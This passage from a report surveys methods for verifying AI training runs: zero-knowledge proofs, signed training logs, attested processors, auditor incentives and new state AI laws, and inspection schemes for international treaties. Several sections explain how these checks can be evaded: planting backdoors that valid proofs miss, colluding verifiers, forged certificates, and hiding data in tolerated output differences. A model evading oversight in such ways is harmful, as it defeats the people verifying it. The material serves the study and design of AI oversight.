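Abbaszadeh and colleagues then tested VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters. Each step used 16 images and took 15 minutes to prove, 24 times faster than with general-purpose methods for linking proofs. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL, which runs on graphics chips, proved a step with 64 examples in under a second for another network of 10 million parameters.

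Proofs for models with billions of parameters cover only LoRA so far. Xia and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with *zkLoRA*, cite *zkLoRA*'s original times as 122 to 249 seconds per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on one 80 GB NVIDIA A100 chip. Committing to the model took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia and colleagues also ran the *zkLoRA* code themselves on the same type of chip.

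| Input length in tokens | 7 billion parameters: proving | 7 billion: checking | 13 billion parameters: proving | 13 billion: checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 s | 12 s | 45 s | 13 s |
| 512 | 76 s | 18 s | 95 s | 20 s |
| 2,048 | 253 s | 40 s | 327 s | 47 s |

Proving 1,000 training steps of the 7-billion-parameter model with the longest inputs would take one chip about 70 hours. The trainer could shorten this by saving the training state at each step and dividing the proofs among many chips. Each verifier would spend 11 hours checking the 1,000 proofs unless the trainer first combined them.

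The slowdown relative to ordinary training is less clear. *zkLoRA* puts it at about a thousandfold, while Xia and colleagues measured an 11,100-fold slowdown for the 7-billion-parameter model with the longest inputs. Their figure implies that an ordinary step takes 0.023 seconds, which seems impossible because the step needs about 55 trillion arithmetic operations and an A100 can do at most 312 trillion a second. The step should therefore take at least 0.18 seconds, which makes the slowdown no more than about 1,400-fold.

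*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports shorter times with the same 2,048 tokens, at 16.8 seconds per step for a small set of added parameters and 31.2 seconds for a set twice as large. Xia and colleagues list its hardware as two to four chips with 80 GB of memory each and could not find a model size, so its times are hard to compare with those in the table.

Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are designed for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 TB. They fit on an 80 GB chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

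### The rounding problem returns

Proof systems work with exact arithmetic, but AI chips round after each operation. The trainer therefore converts the model's numbers to whole numbers or to a fixed number of decimal places, and the proof covers the converted calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that the converted calculation is not the one the chip performed.

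The difference does not matter to a buyer who receives the converted model. If the buyer receives the original, somebody has to decide how far the two may differ. A colluding verifier can then excuse a mismatch as ordinary rounding, as it can in replay schemes.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory how to avoid this. In its proofs, both sides may round, and the public statement contains two limits. An honest trainer whose claimed result is within the smaller limit always passes, and a claim beyond the larger limit almost always fails. The verifier has no discretion over the outcome, though a claim between the limits may pass or fail.

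A cheating trainer could exploit the allowance for rounding in each layer, shrinking its error a little each time until it can't be detected. Das and colleagues prevent this by choosing limits from the input layer backwards, so that a large error in the output stays detectable at every stage. The precision that suffices for this grows with the number of layers.

### A forecast for the largest models

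Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only samples of the training work. They cite an earlier estimate that proving an entire frontier training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. At every training step, the trainer publishes fingerprints of six sets of intermediate values per layer. The auditor's own devices, called network taps, record the traffic between machines. The auditor later picks steps at random. The trainer reruns them and proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match both the fingerprints and the recorded traffic.

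They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the trainer's costs for a run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and a budget of about $100 million. Most of the increase comes from making the chips compute reproducibly. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the proofs.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forecast a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, by mid-2029, but they list 13 open problems that need to be solved first. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

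It also gives the auditor back some discretion. The auditor signs the trainer's final record before anyone reveals the random seed that selects the steps, but an auditor who knows the seed in advance could leak it to the trainer. A dishonest auditor could also tamper with its own taps. Selecting steps with a public random value, as OVIG does, would prevent the leak but not the tampering.

### Proving a score instead of the training

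Some systems avoid most of the computation by proving less. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a finished model before an auditor picks test texts. The trainer then proves how well the model predicts those texts, or how it scores on another measure the auditor chose. The computation this takes doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

With 512 tokens, proving took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. These times cover the main operations in the model but not a complete proof. Checking took less than half a second.

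The proof does not show how the trainer obtained the model. It would still be valid if the model had been trained on forbidden data or contained a backdoor that the test texts never trigger.

Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the procedure and reports the outcome truthfully. Others could expose a false report by checking the proof themselves, but they could not detect whether the auditor had leaked the texts to the trainer before the commitment. A trainer that received the texts early could train on them and then produce a valid proof of an excellent score. The parties could prevent this by drawing the texts from a large pool, again using a public random value that appears after the commitment.

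*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer first commits to the data and the model and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can later request the result of almost any calculation on the data or the model, with a proof that the result is correct.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses a signed log and occasional replays instead of full proofs. A program on the trainer's machine records every update and immediately replays a few of them. It then produces a certificate that other people can check without training anything.

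Storing all the parameters at every step would take too much space, so the program stores a sketch of them. For example, a sketch of a row of three parameters could be their sum. A trainer that secretly changes one parameter has to change at least one other to keep the sum the same. If the program records l different random weighted sums, the trainer has to change at least l + 1 parameters in that row to keep them all the same. The program records a hash of these sums.

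The record of each update contains the sketch from before and after the update, a fingerprint of the batch, and fingerprints of the running values that the training rule stores. It also contains a hash of the previous record. The program signs each record with a single-use key, so nobody can later change or remove a record without breaking the chain.

After recording an update, the program computes a pseudorandom number from the record. If the number is below a set limit, the program replays the update with the declared batch and training rule. It then compares the sketches, the stored running values and one randomly chosen parameter. In the tests, it replayed 1% of updates.

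If a replay always exposes a bad update, and the program replays each update with probability p, then k bad updates all escape with probability

(1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, a single bad update escapes detection 99% of the time, 100 bad updates all escape 37% of the time, and 500 all escape 0.7% of the time.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than this, because a trainer may find changes that the sketch misses. The replay then exposes them only if the one parameter it compares is among those changed. If the trainer alters a single row, the proven chance of catching the update is

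p · (l + 1) / N

where N is the number of parameters in the model. Suppose that N is a billion, a row has 2,048 parameters, and the number of sums is 1% of that, rounded up to 21. The guaranteed chance is then 0.01 × 22 / 10⁹, or about one in 4.5 billion. The theorem therefore gives almost no protection against such changes, and whether they can do harm is a question for experiments.

Liu and Sharma looked for harmful changes of this kind in a model with 100 million parameters. They tried to adjust the parameters to alter the model's output on chosen text while keeping the sketch and its other output the same. The sketch detected every attempt they report. This is encouraging, but they tested only one small model with short texts, and a determined attacker might find a better method.

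### Tests and overheads

In another experiment, Liu and Sharma secretly added, removed or replaced training text. By replaying 1% of updates, the system caught nearly every attack that was large enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. They spread the altered text evenly over the run, which made it easier to detect. An attacker who put it all in ten updates would escape detection about 90% of the time.

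They measured the overhead on models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters, most of them on two NVIDIA H100 chips. For the largest, with 2.02 billion parameters divided between the two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In a short test on a small model, the training loss was identical with and without the system. This overhead is far below that of zero-knowledge proofs, though the runs are small compared with commercial ones.

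### Who can still cheat

Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer may collude fully with the program that produces the certificate, except for one protected component that signs the records. They trust the verifier, but its job is mostly mechanical, and anyone with the certificate, the starting state and the final model can repeat its checks of the signatures and links.

The verifier gives each run a single-use number and must count an abandoned run as a failure, but outsiders can't easily check that it does. A colluding verifier could let the trainer quietly start again whenever a replay exposed a bad update. Liu and Sharma consider this impractical because they expect the trainer to need about 100 full training runs. But it would need that many only if the run contained about 460 bad updates. With 100 bad updates, the trainer would need fewer than three attempts on average, and with one it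 would probably succeed the first time. A public register of every run that starts would make hidden attempts harder.

Trust in the certificate depends mainly on the protected component. In the version that Liu and Sharma analyse mathematically, a cryptographic proof can show that this component ran correctly. That would be slow, so a faster version instead hides the signing keys inside a deliberately scrambled program on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate this program, copy its code or change it without being noticed.

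Liu and Sharma tested this assumption by giving an AI agent running Kimi K3 eight hours to forge a certificate, and it failed. They describe the test as minimal and say they did not carry out a professional security audit. A trainer with a valuable model at stake could have human experts work on a forgery for months. If they succeeded, the forged certificates would pass every check, so adding honest verifiers would not help.

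### Attestation by protected processors

Protected processors can do the same job with hardware. Such a processor runs a program in an area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. It computes a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. The signed hash is called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate, and if the program also signs its result, they can confirm which program produced that result.

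Attested hardware is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the processor does the ordinary calculation once. Developers can also train on standard chips and use protected ones for checks. Xia and colleagues cite a system in which the trainer commits to intermediate values during training, and protected hardware later recomputes a random sample of them. The system slowed training by 11–36%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the trainer had to store 179–304 GB for every 2,048 training examples.

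With attested hardware, as with a mathematical proof, bribing a verifier doesn't help the trainer, but the trainer can target the manufacturer or the processor instead. A dishonest manufacturer could certify a key that belongs to no real chip. The trainer may also have months to attack the processor in its own building. Researchers have broken the protections of several commercial designs. After a successful attack, the trainer can sign false statements that look exactly like genuine ones.

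This makes a failure hard to discover. If an OVIG panel approves a bad interval, someone can replay it later and show that the panel was wrong, but outsiders have nothing to recompute when an attestation is forged. The manufacturer can withdraw a stolen key only after it learns of the theft, which colluders have reason to hide.

Buyers could demand attestations from processors made by two companies, or have ordinary machines replay a sample as well, so that the trainer would have to defeat both safeguards. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that only a handful of companies make suitable chips, which is a problem for agreements between countries that don't trust those companies. They expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years to develop and install.

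### What a valid proof leaves open

All these methods show that a calculation followed its description, but an update can do that and still be harmful. If the declared data contains examples that create a backdoor, the trainer can prove every step of the training and deliver a model with that backdoor. A proof can also show that every example came from an approved list, but the colluders only need to get the bad examples onto the list.

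The starting model raises the same problem. Liu and Sharma make no claim about what the trainer may have hidden in it and rely on the verifier to inspect it. Tests of finished models often miss backdoors, so a trainer could plant one before the recorded run begins and then train honestly.

A proof may also show less than its users think. Xia and colleagues describe how a provider can choose a large model's parameters so that it computes no more than a much smaller model would. A proof that the large model ran would still be valid. In the version of the zkLLM code that they modified for their speed tests, the proof did not depend on the values of the model's parameters, so the check would still succeed if someone changed them. Everyone who ran that check would get the same misleading answer, even if nobody colluded.

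A proof also doesn't rule out further training elsewhere. A trainer can prove one run and then use another model, or secretly continue training the model from that run. A buyer who receives the model can compare its fingerprint with the one in the proof. Someone who only sends questions to the trainer's server needs a separate proof that each answer came from the model produced by the proven run. Finding computers that a trainer never declared takes other methods, which matter most in agreements between states.

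Somebody also has to approve the statement that the trainer proves, including the data, the training rule, any tolerance for rounding and the program that checks the proof. If a panel of five decides by majority vote, the trainer can bribe three members to approve a harmful rule and then truthfully prove that it followed that rule. The trainer needs to do this only once, whereas in OVIG it has to corrupt a new panel for each job. But outsiders have more time to examine one public decision than thousands of separate votes.

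Outsiders can judge whether the training was acceptable only if the statement being proved is public. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* notes that proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure, which many companies treat as a trade secret. To make their scheme acceptable to those companies, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the model's design and the description of each training step private. Outsiders can then confirm that the trainer followed the procedure it committed to, but they cannot read the procedure. To have it judged, the trainer must show it to an inspector in confidence, and everyone else must trust that the inspector was not bribed.

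## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit (a field experiment and new AI laws)

A company has little need to bribe an auditor that it chose, pays and can replace next year. The auditor knows that it could lose the client if it gives an unfavorable report, so it has a reason to approve bad work even if nobody proposes a deal. Dong and colleagues designed rewards for reporting collusion, but these would not help here because there is no agreement to report.

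Let π be the auditor's yearly profit from a client, n the number of further years it expects to keep that client by approving its work, q the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and L what the auditor would then lose. If an honest report would end the relationship, a false one pays on average when

(1 − q) · nπ > qL

Suppose the auditor makes $1 million a year from a client and hopes to keep that client for four more years. If the chance of exposure is 2%, only a loss of more than $196 million would deter a false report. If the chance is 20%, a loss of more than $16 million would be enough. If an outsider assigns the auditors and the client cannot dismiss them, the auditor's future income no longer depends on pleasing the client, so the client would have to offer a bribe to get a false report.

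### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment that tested such a change with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state's High Court had introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

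The rules barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors that filed false reports. But the regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. For 24,000 rupees, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

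The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a reformed system and left the others under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
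- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat measurements backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

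### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also did backchecks at some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit in the backchecks and in the auditors' reports.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
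| Difference, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the usual system, auditors often falsely reported readings just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. The reform reduced the auditors' share to 39%, but only 14% of the backchecks at those plants fell in that range, so some false reporting continued.

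Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the reformed system than at a plant under the other system. So the improvement can't have come only from the more honest firms joining the reform.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary) lower at plants under the reformed audit system than at plants under the usual one. Most of the decrease was in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the usual system. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between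 0.11 and 0.14.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

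Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every reformed plant got the same package. Random assignment of auditors, central payment, higher fees and backchecks all started together. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and reported pollution at the reformed plants then rose sharply. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change that year could have caused the rise.

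Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent readings, or pass some of the fee back to the plant. Without random assignment, plants would still prefer lenient auditors. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to skip the work. A law that copies only one part may therefore achieve much less than the experiment did.

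The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, Duflo and colleagues note, the backcheckers might start colluding with the auditors.

### Applying the result to a training run

A second auditor could recheck a training run more precisely than it could recheck a factory's emissions. Pollution changes from day to day, so an honest reading may differ from a repeat reading taken ten days later. If the trainer has published commitments to its checkpoints, the second auditor can replay the same interval the first one approved, although rounding differences remain.

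But the recheck would cost more than rechecking a pollution sample and require far more access. A replay needs the training data, the code and suitable chips, rather than a visit and a laboratory. Few developers would want to show all this to one outside firm, let alone two. A sampled check would also usually miss a single bad update, as in OVIG.

The number of companies matters too. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants, which gave the researchers enough readings to rank the auditors by accuracy. Only a few companies train the largest models, so an auditor might check one or two of them a year, and a ranking based on so few results would mostly reflect luck. Random assignment also offers less protection if only three audit firms are qualified, because the developer can build relationships with all three.

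Under both systems in Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls just for that day. A developer that knows which training run an auditor will inspect can likewise make sure that run follows the rules. Having the auditor choose the run after training would prevent this, provided the developer had recorded every run.

### Illinois requires an audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July. Each developer hires its own auditor. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

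Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But an auditor can be legally independent of a developer and still hope for next year's contract, as the audit firms in Gujarat did.

According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. It also protects whistleblowers and allows civil penalties. The summary does not mention a state body that accredits or removes auditors, or a second audit by someone else.

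State agencies also receive information directly from developers. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and reports of serious safety incidents, due within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. Because developers write these reports themselves, the reports do not independently check the auditor.

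### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. The first, Senate Bill 813, requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

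The full text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets the assessed company pay such an organisation at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report but does not stop the company from choosing a more lenient organisation next time. The agency must write procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements. Each organisation must report yearly on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about individual developers.

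An earlier draft would have made approval more valuable by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped this provision. An audit can still serve as evidence in court, but it is not conclusive.

The second law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must describe its methods and qualifications. The register must state that a listing is not an endorsement.

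CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules on auditor independence. An auditor may not have financial or other ties to the audited company that could reasonably impair its judgment, but a reasonable fee for the audit does not count. An auditor also may not audit its own work or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but they can accept one as soon as the audit ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait a year.

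The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The report must explain any gaps in evidence or access, which would make it harder to hide that the company withheld records. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years, so an investigator could re-examine an audit later. The state may investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the accountancy board.

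| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | No |
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The law leaves this to the parties |
| Who pays? | The developer, as the client | The developer may pay at market rates | The developer may pay a reasonable fee |
| Who approves auditors? | LegiScan's summary names nobody | The state designates them | The state registers them without endorsing them |
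| Who can remove them? | LegiScan's summary names nobody | The state can end the designation | The state can strike them off the register |
| Who receives the results? | The law requires reporting and publication | The law does not say | The audited company |
| Does a second auditor repeat the work? | LegiScan's summary mentions no repeat | Not required | Not required |

Neither California law stops a developer from replacing an auditor after an unfavourable report, or provides for random assignment of auditors or payment from a central fund. A complaints system is a weak substitute for backchecks, because somebody has to notice a false report before complaining about it.

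These laws cover developers' practices and the risks of their systems, not individual training updates. An auditor might check whether a company follows its published safety framework without replaying any training steps, and so could honestly approve the company's practices even though one of its models contained a bad update.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily offered to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it.

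Embedded evaluators could notice problems while a model is still in training. But the companies can withdraw a voluntary offer, and an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has the same reason to be lenient as a hired auditor. Its independence would depend on who chooses and pays it, whether it can publish criticism without permission, and whether the company can remove it.

Even an outside investigation can depend on the company's help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in which OpenAI's models took part. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A company that can give an investigator this much help can also refuse it, though the help doesn't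 show that METR's findings were biased.

### Should developers choose their auditors?

Letting developers choose their auditors has practical advantages. Few outsiders understand large training runs, and a developer knows which skills an audit of its systems requires. It may also give more access to a firm it trusts with its code, data and unreleased models. An auditor that stays for several years doesn't have to learn the company's systems from scratch for each audit.

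Reputation may also keep an auditor honest when the company chooses it, since a report from a firm known for leniency is worth less. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But the higher fees did not prevent widespread false reporting, and they note that in the United States, reporting has not stayed reliable without oversight, even in markets with only a few large auditors.

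Most of the practical advantages do not depend on the developer choosing the auditor. A regulator could approve a small pool of qualified firms, bind them to confidentiality and let the developer object to any that also work for a competitor. It could then assign each developer a firm at random for several years and pay the firm from fees collected from all developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. The main difficulty would be access. A developer can obstruct an auditor it did not want, so the regulator would need the power to demand records and punish refusals.

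## Rival states as each other's verifiers

A regulator can assign honest auditors only if it wants to know the truth. Under a treaty that limits AI training, a government may want its own companies to exceed the limit, and it can order them to hide the evidence. Designs for verifying such treaties therefore treat a state and its companies as one colluding trainer and take the verifiers from a rival state, which loses if the trainer cheats. For example, the United States and China would inspect each other's data centres. Any state's inspectors can raise an alarm.

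Arms control offers precedents. Shavit noted in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random under the START treaties in return for certainty about American missiles. Other treaties rely on international staff. The chemical weapons organisation in The Hague has about 100 inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 sites, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). The centre expects an AI treaty to combine existing approaches.

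### Snapshots on the chip

Shavit designed an early version of such a system. In it, a register tracks every advanced AI chip from the factory to its owner. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupts the work at random moments and copies the model parameters in memory. The owner stores the copy, and the firmware saves a fingerprint of it. Because the timing is random, the trainer can't swap in harmless parameters just before the firmware makes a copy.

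Inspectors pick chips at random from the register. They confirm each serial number, read the saved fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The trainer must then explain every snapshot with a training record, which contains the data, the settings and regular checkpoints. To keep the record secret, both sides use a "trusted cluster", a set of computers with no outside connection. The trainer loads the record onto the cluster, which replays parts of it to check whether they lead to the snapshot. The inspectors learn only whether the run passed.

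Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 9.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly what a 280-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla would need. A snapshot from before the limit proves nothing, so the calculation covers a trainer that goes on to twice the limit. At perfect efficiency, the forbidden half would keep 314 NVIDIA H100 chips busy for a year. If the trainer owns 100,000 chips, each chip has a 95% chance of saving a snapshot in a given month, and inspectors check 771 chips over the year, their chance of finding at least one incriminating snapshot is

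1 − (1 − 0.00314 × 0.95)⁷⁷¹ ≈ 90%

That is about 63 chips a month. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the trainer, because inspectors get more chances to draw each one.

A government can make a violation harder to detect by pooling chips from several companies. If ten companies have 100,000 chips each and the government makes each contribute 31, then 771 inspections at one company have only about a 20% chance of detecting the violation. Shavit proposes treating all companies as one large trainer, which in this case takes 7,710 inspections to restore the 90% chance. For ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

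The training record is the weak point, because a trainer that made the forbidden model knows exactly how it did so, and a state may be willing to spend more on forging a record of harmless training than it spent on the real training. Shavit suggests that trainers publish fingerprints of their data and settings before they start, and that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, but he leaves a provably secure check to future research. He also warns that a chipmaker could collude with the trainer and sign firmware that secretly skips the snapshots.

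### Equipment that neither side has to trust

More recent proposals move the monitoring off the chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose network taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps fingerprint all traffic. An auditor can later demand the data behind a fingerprint and have it examined in a facility that keeps it confidential.

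*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how two hostile states could run this system on existing data centres. The trainer keeps the traffic in its own storage, and the verifier's tap sends out only fingerprints of it. A passive splitter, a piece of glass fibre that divides a beam of light, gives the trainer a copy of the tap's signal, so the trainer can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else.

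The verifier then picks random fingerprints, and the trainer brings the matching data into a sealed auditing room on the trainer's territory. Each side recomputes the work on its own equipment, and the two compare results. The verifier can also use a very simple computer it trusts to pass the job to a fast chip it doesn't trust. The simple computer gives the chip the inputs but withholds the trainer's claimed result, so the chip can match that result only by doing the calculation.

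Shavit's cluster has to contain processors that both sides trust, which may be impossible. Researchers have hidden malicious changes in a chip's chemical composition without adding any circuitry, and such changes are almost undetectable even under an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as splitters and one-way links. Either side can remove a part without warning and take it apart in a laboratory.

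Network taps at the boundary of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the facility's price, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Training is harder to monitor because most of its traffic stays inside the building, where chips constantly exchange results. Cankaya expects taps inside the building to be introduced in phases.

### Approved models or permitted training

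Researchers disagree about how much a treaty should try to verify. One option is to verify only inference, the running of finished models. Each data centre would be allowed to run only models on an agreed list, and inspectors would recompute a sample of its answers to check that it complied.

Checking inference is much simpler than checking training, where every step depends on the steps before it. An answer depends on one model and one input, so a verifier can recompute it separately from other answers. The verifier only has to establish whether the model is on the list, and nobody has to reveal training data. Developers also have commercial reasons to want such checks. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers hosted by the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, notes that the checks would let a customer or auditor confirm that the model in use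 is the one outsiders evaluated.

A data centre could answer questions with an approved model while secretly training another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) points out that most chips that run AI can also train it, so a state that claims to be doing only inference has to prove it. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that inference checks would slow training substantially only if they accounted for nearly all the computation, wiped the machines' memory every few minutes, or left almost no room for hidden messages in the output. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

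Hidden messages matter because several data centres could use them to train a model together. If verifiers accept small differences between an original answer and a recomputed one, a trainer can encode data in those differences. A data centre that sends out 1 GB of answers per second and can hide data in 1% of that output could smuggle out all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model, about 140 GB, in about four hours. If it could use only 0.01%, the same transfer would take 16 days, too slow for a training run that has to combine results often.

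Those who want to verify training also argue that a treaty may need to allow some training. If inspectors can check only inference, the parties must either ban all large-scale training, including harmless work, or leave it unmonitored. An approved model may also contain a backdoor that only a check of its training would have exposed. As a compromise, the parties could start by verifying only inference and test each new model before adding it to the approved list, but such tests often miss backdoors.

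Some treaty proposals favour restricting AI training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training while preserving access to current, safe applications. *Article VII* is draft treaty text published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence. It would let an international agency slow the connections between chips so that they could run models but not train large ones. If the agency still couldn't verify what the chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off.

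Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists two goals for verification: confirming that a data centre runs an approved model, and confirming that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo, which builds verification equipment, asks governments and companies to say which goal they need most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

### Prototypes and plans

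Most working prototypes check inference. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented one that recomputes a model's outputs despite small differences between machines. Other researchers reported early attempts to recognise what type of work a chip is doing from its power consumption, which reveals little about the model itself. Amodo describes its own pilot recomputation system. Network taps are a mature technology in other fields. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic.

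The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary lists assurance about training as a topic for future research. Shavit's scheme of snapshots and training records is a high-level design, and Cankaya calls his auditing room a working draft that experts still need to attack. The prototypes come from research groups and a company, so they do not show how rival governments would behave when a check fails.

Recomputing training also requires reproducible results from every program involved, including the software that loads the data. If monitoring makes honest work much slower, companies have more reason to move it to unmonitored computers.

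### Undeclared computing

All these checks cover only computers that the verifiers know about. In the worked example, a state that hid 314 chips from the register could complete the forbidden half of the run without any risk of the 771 inspections detecting it. Real training is less efficient, so the state might need to hide several times as many chips, but that is still a small fraction of 100,000.

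*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to find unauthorised training and data centres. Some need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to conceal, and spies or whistleblowers may report what satellites miss. Smaller sites are harder to find, and a state could split a training run among them.

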